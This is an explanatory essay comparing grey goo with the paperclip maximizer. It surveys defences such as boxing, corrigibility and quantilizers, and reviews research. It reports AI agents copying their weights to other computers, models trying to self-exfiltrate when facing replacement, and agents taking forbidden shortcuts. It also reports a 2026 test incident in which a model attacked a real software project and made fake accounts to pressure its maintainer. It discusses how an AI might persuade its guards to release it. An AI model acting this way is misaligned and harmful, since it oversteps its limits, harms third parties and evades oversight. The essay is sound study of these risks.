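Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, said that systems without self-replication were also simpler and more efficient. Much of what a self-sufficient replicator has to carry, such as its protective shell, does not help make the product a customer wants, so companies would have a commercial reason to choose the safer design. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already recommended a relatively large, self-contained factory with central control over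 what it could make.

Grey goo is still possible even though factories make replicators unnecessary. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they considered weapons made in factories a more serious problem than grey goo. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the move away from replicators was largely political and that people would still need them to fight malicious ones. Under Freitas's condition, Kurzweil could be right if an attack outgrew the defenders' stocks, because only defenders that multiplied just as fast could then catch up. Large stocks and early detection are meant to prevent that situation.

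### The same defences against a planner

The built-in safeguards protect against chance errors but are weaker against an opponent that can plan. A mutant that needs an artificial vitamin will probably starve, but a planner could work out how to make the vitamin or do without it. Encrypting the blueprint stops random errors, but a designer could write a new blueprint and encrypt it correctly.

A replicator that can't act without broadcast instructions is safe only if the right people send them, so this defence would offer little protection against a machine that had gained control of the transmitter.

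Walls have a similar weakness because people have to communicate with whatever is behind them. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to send and receive only text, might persuade its handlers to release it. As what he called preliminary experimental evidence, he cited role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played the machine and talked the person guarding it into letting it out. A few games between people, whose conversations Yudkowsky kept private, are weak evidence about real machines, but they do show that the strength of the wall may matter less than the guard's judgement.

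Satellites would look for heat, which is unavoidable when taking a planet apart, however intelligent the agent doing it. But by the time they detected it, it might be too late to act. A capable system that expected people to interfere would have a reason to hide its intentions until they no longer could.

An active shield has the most trouble, because Freitas's condition treats t_d and τ as fixed. Suppose defenders with a fifth of the attackers' mass face replicators with a τ of 100 seconds and a t_d of 10 seconds. The defenders have twice the mass they need. If a planner then redesigns the replicators so that each takes five times as long to find and destroy, the defenders have less than half the mass they need. Freitas assumed that the two sides had equal technology. To guarantee equal technology against a superintelligence, the shield would have to invent new methods as fast as its target,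 which would make it a superintelligence too. Joy's autoimmune problem would then be whether the shield's own goals were safe.

Like an AI, a clever person who released replicators deliberately could get round many of these safeguards. This is partly why Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse so far above accidents as a risk.

Not building the machine still works as a defence when the machine would be able to plan, but it is hard to get everyone to agree and to define what is banned. Inspectors could recognise a foraging replicator by what it does, but two AI systems with very different goals might run on identical hardware and give identical answers.

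In one respect, though, AI has turned out easier to police than the nanotechnology of these scenarios. Bostrom feared that people could build replicators out of sight, but training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips and large data centres that are hard to hide. This advantage ends once a model is trained, since anyone who obtains it can copy it and run it with much less hardware.

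Limiting a machine's resources also remains a partial defence against a paperclip maximizer. A planner with no money, no network connection and little computing power can carry out fewer plans, however clever it is. But people build capable systems to get work done, and most work needs some of these resources. The limits also have to be in place while the system is still too weak to get round them.

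### Choosing the goal and keeping the right to change it

The paperclip example suggested giving the machine a better goal, a defence that makes no sense for grey goo. Bostrom considered this the best way to ensure that a superintelligence would be beneficial. Its top goal, he wrote, should be friendliness towards all humans and probably many other creatures. The programmers wouldn't have to define this in every detail, because they could ask the machine to estimate what people would want if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it.

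Bostrom also argued that a friendly machine would stay friendly, at least in the sense that it would not deliberately change its goal, just as a real friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. But by the same reasoning, a machine with the wrong goal would keep it. Bostrom wanted designers to build in an explicit, clearly identified top goal so that this stability would work in their favour, which leaves little room for a mistake.

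One proposed defence against a paperclip maximizer is corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, treats it as a mathematical problem about an off switch. Suppose a machine expects to make a million more paperclips if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off, and it estimates a 10% chance of being switched off. Disabling the switch is then worth 100,000 paperclips to it.

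One solution is to reward the machine for being switched off. If its score rises by exactly the right amount whenever somebody uses the switch, it gains nothing by disabling the switch. A larger reward would give it a reason to provoke people into switching it off. Even the right reward only makes the machine indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to put switches in any new machines it builds. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

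Developers of today's AI models can describe the conduct they want and train a model towards it, rather than writing a score for paperclips and attaching an off switch. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, describes one such attempt, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

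This last requirement goes directly against the reasoning of the paperclip maximizer, for which a failed task is the worst result. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A code can define the developers' goal but cannot ensure that training produces it, so it protects better against a misspecified goal than against a mislearned one.

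### Optimizing less

A machine might also be safer if it searched less hard for the best plan. Designers could set deadlines or penalties for effort that would stop a machine from checking its million paperclips for ever, but they have to think of the right limits. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that does not require designers to list everything that could go wrong.

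A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as the plans a human factory manager might come up with, and the probability of each. It ranks them by the number of paperclips each is expected to produce, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 1%, it picks at random from the top ten.

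Keeping only the top fraction makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe and also yield the most paperclips. A maximizer would choose that plan every time, while a quantilizer with q = 1% would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

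The guarantee weakens as the machine makes more decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. A larger q makes the machine safer but less effective, and at q = 1 it merely imitates the manager. Ordinary behaviour also has to be safe and include some plans worth choosing. A quantilizer would probably be good at running a paperclip factory in a familiar way, but it would be much less useful for a problem that no human manager would ever solve.

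Something similar is easy to do with a language model. If a model writes 100 answers and a program picks the highest-scoring one, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. But the bound is only as good as the model's ordinary answers, which may be less ordinary if developers have already trained the model hard for high scores.

### Services instead of agents

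Drexler eventually made the same argument about AI that he had made about nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that people could have superhuman AI without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. Instead, they could build many services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking someone else's design, with limited time and resources.

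Drexler applied this to AI research as well. Improving AI consists of many separate tasks, including proposing new methods, running experiments and testing the results. AI services could speed up all of these while people decided what to build next. Progress could then be very fast without one machine rewriting itself until it is far more intelligent than anybody else, as happens in the usual story. His factories could also multiply very fast, and neither process would require a self-contained, free-living machine.

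The comparison is good but incomplete. Drexler argued for factories on the grounds that nobody needs a free-living replicator and that turning factory parts into one would be very difficult. The first argument applies fairly well to AI, but the second doesn't, because services can be easy to connect. A short program might be enough to take a service that makes plans, another that carries them out and a third that judges the results, and run them in a loop with an open-ended goal. A fabricator from a nanofactory would still need a shell, a digestive system and a way to move.

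AI companies also have less commercial reason to stop at services. Free-living replicators would be worse products than factories, but an AI that finishes a whole job is often a better product than one that waits for instructions at every step. So AI companies have built agents. Many of these do one job for a customer and stop, which makes them bounded in Drexler's sense, and he never claimed that services could not include such agents. His proposal now depends on keeping the jobs bounded.

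Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

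Used in that way, a system that only estimates probabilities would be a kind of active shield. It offers a partial answer to Joy because it has no aim of its own that could turn against the people it protects. But it could still make a systematic mistake, and it would have to foresee the effects of plans made by a very capable agent. People could also ask it for a plan and carry out the plan themselves.

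### Did the paperclip image make defence look too hard?

The paperclip maximizer is hard to defend against partly because of how its inventors described it. The score it maximizes covers the whole future, so it never finishes and has strong reason to resist correction. In Bostrom's version, it may also have no rivals strong enough to stop it. The remaining defences all have to be applied before such a machine is running.

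Developers can give AI systems short tasks, restrict what they can reach, use one system to check another and correct mistakes while the systems are still weak enough to correct. The paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to whether these measures work, because by definition it lacks the properties they rely on. To that extent, the image made defence look harder than it is, and it drew attention to the perfect goal and away from more modest protections.

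Grey goo can mislead in the opposite direction, because it makes defence look like a large engineering project. One person who plans an attack well can defeat much of a shield designed only to find mindless machines. The paperclip example rightly focuses on planning. A sufficiently capable optimizer with a bad goal could also defeat most of the modest protections, so their value depends on how long systems remain correctable and how much developers learn in that time.

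This also affects Bostrom's 2003 advice to build superintelligence as soon as possible, partly as a protection against nanotechnology. Delay mainly gives people time to think about the goal if only the choice of goal matters, but it is considerably more useful than he allowed if developers can improve the other defences by practising on weaker systems.

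## Has anything like either process been observed?

Nobody has seen either disaster, but researchers have tested parts of both. They have studied whether machines, cells and AI systems can copy themselves, and whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seek power or overshoot a target while pursuing an ordinary goal.

The closest thing to runaway copying by machines has happened on computer networks. Slammer, a worm that appeared in January 2003, sent copies of itself to random internet addresses and at first doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds. It reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. Growth slowed after a few minutes because the copies were using up the network capacity they needed to spread. Like grey goo, Slammer followed one fixed routine, and it could infect only computers with one specific flaw. An AI system able to find new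 flaws would not have that restriction.

### Language models that copy themselves

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the separate skills an AI agent would need to copy itself. The agent has to obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on another computer and keep the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would pass such a task slightly more than half the time, and it would rarely get through every stage in a single run.

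Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence. They prompted an agent to break into another computer on a laboratory network, install a complete copy of a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the copy responded to requests. The table gives some of the results, with success rates that exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | What it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
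|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate would not apply to the next round of copying, because the copies would be Qwen models, which succeed much less often. Still, the rate for Claude rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and developers have released stronger models since.

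In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, with no human help after the first prompt. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If the number of copies kept doubling at that rate, there would be over 100 million within a day. But each copy needs a poorly defended computer with a powerful graphics processor, and these would run out long before then, as the chemicals do in Drexler's bottle.

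The population also grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy on average. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable computers. Real targets would often be harder than the laboratory ones, which each had one easy flaw and no other defences. Even in the laboratory, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one try per step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

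The agents exploited a different flaw at each step of the chain, and some, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first computer. A replicator short of sulphur can't look for another source in this way. But the agents only took over computers that people had already built, and could not make a processor from leaves or any other material.

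They also copied themselves because the prompt told them to. There is less evidence about what models do without such an instruction. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Neither study shows how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer treats it as grounds for delaying a release.

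Natural selection needs variation, which exact copying of files does not produce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested ways of reproducing that allow variation, including models that mutate their own weights and models that teach a "child" from their own output. Small models could evolve, and selection improved them, fitted them to narrow niches and lowered their mutation rates. A language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which may stop its evolution. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that accurate copiers would not evolve into planners, although the evidence comes from small models. Reproduction by teaching is still too expensive and technically difficult for large models.

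### Frog cells that gather copies

Living cells have come closer than any robot to copying themselves from loose parts. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues described clusters of about 3,000 frog embryo cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the swimming clusters swept the loose cells into piles. Piles that were large enough stuck together, grew hairs and became new swimmers, which could make piles too.

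The clusters assemble their offspring by pushing material around, rather than by dividing or giving birth. This is close to the kind of copying that von Neumann imagined for machines, and no other known organism, including frogs, reproduces this way. But the offspring tended to be smaller than their parents, and the process stopped after two generations at most. The team then used a computer program to search for a better shape and found one that resembles the letter C. Clusters cut to that shape reproduced for up to four generations.

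The loose cells are already alive, carry their own energy supply and stick together on their own, so a cluster only has to collect them. The clusters are more like the robotic arms that Freitas and Merkle described, which can build more arms only if somebody supplies finished parts, than like grey goo. Copying ends once the loose cells run out or the swimming clusters leave the dish.

### Mirror-image bacteria

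Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, are a much more serious biological comparison. Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause unprecedented harm, and recommended that nobody make them. Several of these scientists had once hoped to create mirror cells.

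Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many immune receptors would not fit mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium that entered a person, animal or plant might therefore multiply with little resistance. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside it, and many microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it.

This resembles Drexler's fear of a tough replicator that spreads on the wind and meets no effective enemies. By a common estimate, viruses kill about a fifth of the bacteria in the ocean every day. A population that escapes those losses can spread even if it grows slowly.

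Drexler's replicators could digest nearly anything, but mirror bacteria would be unable to use much of the food around them. The mirrored structure that would protect them from enemies would also give their enzymes the wrong shape for it. They would have to live mainly on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Engineers could add enzymes for common sugars, or make mirror versions of bacteria that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Even then, the bacteria would leave most of the living world's matter unconverted, though they could still cause a global catastrophe by infecting organisms and disrupting ecosystems.

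Mirror bacteria would also be able to evolve, whereas engineers could try to design a nanomachine that doesn't. Adamala and colleagues did not trust built-in safeguards such as dependence on an artificial nutrient, partly because somebody could deliberately remove them. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large effort to create. Chemists have made some of the components, including a mirror-image enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, but a living cell needs many more.

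Scientists followed the warning with a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and more meetings later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The main disagreement is over where research should stop before reaching that point. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and colleagues did not want to ban them. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued for continuing that work. A mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build proteins, is a harder case because it would help make drugs but also bring a mirror cell much closer.

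Joy's proposal of relinquishment is more likely to work for mirror bacteria than it was for nanotechnology. Few laboratories could even try to make a mirror bacterium, and most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, so little would be lost by giving up the organism.

### Do language models seek power?

Yufei He and colleagues set out to test the paperclip argument directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They wrote 76 scenarios in which a model might advance its task by avoiding shutdown, hacking, copying itself, hiding its actions, pretending to share its developers' aims or deceiving people. A second model judged whether each response showed this kind of reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, showed it more often than models trained on human ratings of their answers. One would expect this if rewarding results makes a model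 more likely to pursue useful means, such as staying switched on.

A later test complicates that explanation. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios on 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, saved at successive stages of training. The rate was 25% before preference training, 46% early in the reinforcement learning that followed, and 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22%, though the researchers tested only the first and last versions. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, and such tasks offer little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown.

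The peak of 46% is the least reliable figure. Two judge models agreed on only 55% of the responses at that stage, compared with 88% for the final version. The researchers also limited every response to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. A model that reasons at length can reach that limit before answering, so the judges may sometimes have received only the beginning of its reasoning.

Wording has an even larger effect. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of each scenario. The instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B gave power-seeking answers 82% of the time when urged to finish the task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and 3% of the time when forbidden to deceive or resist shutdown. A paperclip maximizer would not abandon its plans because of such a passage, so the model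 looks obedient rather than single-minded. However, anyone who wants the dangerous behaviour can also prompt the model to produce it.

Writing about how to avoid shutdown is also much easier than avoiding it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's money or disabling the controls that were about to shut down a machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), though the rules allowed it in 18 of those. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

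Comparing the test conditions helps explain why models took the shortcut. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't.

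That last comparison is good evidence that usefulness influences what models do, which is the basic premise of instrumental convergence. It does not show that different final goals lead to the same means, or that models want to keep power after the task ends. In most cases the model tried the official route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also warn that some earlier tests exaggerated the problem. One study reported that models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but a follow-up found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that the claim that AI systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down needs much more evidence.

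### A quantity that would not stop growing

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can stop once they have enough of something. In their simplest game, a model must keep one quantity near a target while random changes push it up and down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, usually kept it there for all 100 steps.

A harder version has two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The model can add to either but never subtract, so after an overshoot it has to wait for random changes to bring the quantity down. It earns one point for each unit it adds. If a quantity is more than ten units from its target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the difference.

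Models often played sensibly at first and then kept increasing one of the quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 75 units, then 80, then 85, with occasional pauses, until it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target. The last of those additions earned 325 points, while the penalty for the overshoot was almost 110,000.

In another game, the model divides ten units per step between two totals and should keep them balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku added all ten units to the same total on each of the last 90 steps. On the final step, it gained about one point from the addition and lost 460 for the imbalance.

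These runs look like a paperclip maximizer, except that growth ruined the score instead of raising it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may have fallen back on an assumption that more is better, or may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent moves. The steady increase from 75 to 80 to 85 fits the second explanation well. If it is right, the models behaved more like a replicator repeating its routine than an optimizer comparing plans.

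The evidence is also limited. Each model played each game only ten times, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs, without calculating how often the failures occurred. Still, the games show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it, which a short test would miss.

### The July 2026 test incident

The closest real case to the paperclip argument so far came from a security test described in AISI's *Incident Report*. The Institute tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, the Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that some of the models had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test.

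According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 such incidents in 122 attempts across two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI (2026) states that they caused no real-world harm.

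The task was harmless, and nobody had told the model to attack a stranger's project. It did so because attacking seemed like a way to get the data, just as Omohundro's chess robot robs a bank as a means to its goal. But the model did not try to gather resources without limit or resist shutdown. The task also had a natural end, since the model would have had no further use for the project once it had the data.

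It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

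This gap between answers and actions is another reason not to read much into GPT-4o's sensible reply to Thorstad's cancer question. Mythos 5 may have failed to apply what it knew, or settled on the belief that let it continue, so the gap does not show that it had a hidden goal.

Anthropic has examined four other incidents in which Claude had better grounds for such a belief. The testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In the AISI replays, by contrast, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

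In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if they believed the target was real.

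## How did grey goo lose its credibility?

Grey goo lost its credibility through about four years of public argument, though no experiment ruled it out. The argument began with Joy's essay in Wired in April 2000 and ended when Drexler himself withdrew the idea in June 2004.

Before that, grey goo had spread mainly as entertainment. Omni, an American science and science fiction magazine, introduced Drexler's nanotechnology to a large readership in November 1986, and novelists took up his replicators. Drexler later explained that he had described the worst case because he feared that people excited by the benefits, such as curing cancer, would ignore the dangers. He expected to cause readers some discomfort, but did not expect swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the technology.

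Grey goo began to matter to people with research budgets in 2000. That year the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across its agencies, which reported spending about $1.1 billion on it in 2005. Little of this research involved assemblers. The physicist Richard Jones, in *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology*, describes it as a mixed collection of technologies that had only their small scale in common. But Joy told the readers of Wired in 2000 that nanotechnology might destroy the biosphere, and all of this research was called "nanotechnology", a name Drexler had made popular, even the work of chemists who had never thought of designing a replicator.

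### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, became Drexler's best-known critic. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, and he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. His criticism was friendly at first. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at Foresight's own conference, then described two obstacles to assemblers in an interview that David Pescovitz published as *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

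Smalley set out the same obstacles more fully in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001). According to extracts that Finney posted online, Smalley first argued that each bond between atoms depends on the exact position of every atom nearby. A robot arm inserting one atom would therefore also have to control its neighbours, and Smalley pictured an extra arm for each of them. In 1997 he had estimated that 10 or 20 atoms are critically involved in a reaction. Each can move in three directions, so controlling 20 atoms means controlling 60 separate movements.

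The "fat fingers" problem is that the arms won't fit in the space where the reaction happens, which is about one nanometre across. The arms are made of atoms, and a cubic nanometre of diamond contains only about 176 atoms, so there is no room for 20 arms. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm often can't release it in the right place. Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

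In 1997, Smalley had told Pescovitz that a robot finger could not do the chemistry by itself, but that with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "I think you can do it." Four years later, he treated the same obstacles as insurmountable. Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* answers a second article in the same issue, in which the Harvard chemist George Whitesides also questioned assemblers.

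### A novel and a prince

In Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller *Prey*, as summarized by University of Toronto Magazine, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and "infect" people, causing them to melt. Unlike Drexler's replicators, these machines fight humanity for survival, a plot that has little to do with Freitas's calculations.

In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He had raised concerns about nanotechnology, but he wrote the following year that he had never used the term and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at their workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some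 experts there were more concerned that nanotubes and other very small particles might harm people's health. The final report, in July 2004, treated self-replicating machines as too remote to concern regulators and called for research on whether the particles were toxic.

### Drexler and Smalley in print

Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter in the spring of 2003. Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

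Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot on the workpiece. The atoms in the molecule are already bonded to each other, so they don't need to be held separately. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without such fingers. This is a good answer to the fat fingers problem as Smalley had stated it.

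An illustration printed with the letters suggests an answer to the sticky fingers problem too. A tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it between two carbon atoms on the workpiece, where it attaches. The tool then turns 90 degrees, breaking one part of the double bond, and pulls away, breaking the other. Stickiness matters less if the carbon bonds more firmly to the workpiece than to the tool. That depends on the tool and workpiece, so stickiness may defeat some designs but does not rule out all of them.

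Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked how a nanobot would use one. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that machinery that works in water can't make crystals of silicon, steel or most other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring molecules together and keep apart those that might react wrongly. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers would change the position, the ingredients or the neighbouring groups of atoms, or make something else. He expected well-chosen steps to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

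Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions to produce the intended one. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably this way.

This was Smalley's best point, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations, not a working machine. But a short list of reactions might be enough, because a replicator only has to turn its food into its own parts, not make steel or radios. Nobody has shown whether a dry, diamond-like machine could have a complete set of such reactions. Smalley's statement about water was also too sweeping, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water.

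Restricting replicators to water-based chemistry would not make all of them safe. Smalley thought a water-based nanobot would have many vulnerabilities, but mirror bacteria would also be water-based and might have few natural enemies.

Smalley ended the last letter by describing a talk he had recently given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays about nanotechnology beforehand. Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he found most of the writers deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty essays picked from hundreds are weak evidence of public fear, but the complaint shows that Smalley objected to the effects of believing in replicators as well as to the chemistry.

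### What Congress asked and what it learned

Two days after the exchange appeared, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and called for two special studies by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science.

One study was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a technically feasible way to make materials and devices. The other was to assess whether responsible development of nanotechnology required standards, guidelines or strategies. At the end of 2003, grey goo was still credible enough that Congress listed self-replicating machines, their release in nature, and defensive technologies among the matters for the second study to cover.

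Congress had asked about the feasibility of self-assembly, in which molecules come together by themselves, as water molecules do in a snowflake. The wording was odd, because an assembler does not work that way. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) therefore answered that question and then considered the broader one.

The committee found that self-assembly works for simple products but not for very complex ones, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If one atom in a million ends up in the wrong place, a machine with 70 million atoms, Freitas's minimum for a basic assembler, would contain about 70 errors.

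The committee did not side with either man on molecular manufacturing. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, or how fast, accurately and efficiently it would work. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to recent studies of "space elevators", long cables for climbing into orbit. People reached space by rocket 58 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

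A few experiments showed that the problems Smalley called fat and sticky fingers did not make control of single atoms impossible. One group used the extremely sharp needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring about every step of a simple organic reaction. Others used the microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 Australian researchers used that method to introduce single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites. But the work was slow and very difficult, the silicon experiment needed an almost perfect surface, and digesting a leaf would be much harder.

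Congress had asked about self-replicating machines, but the committee's study of responsible development concentrated on research into environmental, health and safety effects. This included two experiments in which carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of mice and rats. The National Research Council's summary of this part of the study does not mention self-replicating machines. It was sensible to put particles first, since workers were already handling them.

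### Drexler's withdrawal

On 9 June 2004, a journal of the Institute of Physics in London published the paper in which Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories without free-living replicators. The Institute announced it in a press release headed *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Nine days later, Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" in an article for Times Higher Education.

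He gave two main reasons. Factories were the better design, so nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. The fear of grey goo also distracted from what people might deliberately do with nanotechnology amid economic and military competition. Drexler had moved toward the factory idea gradually. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that his first paper, in 1981, took living cells as its model, so he began with self-replication. By 1992, his technical book *Nanosystems* described a non-biological approach.

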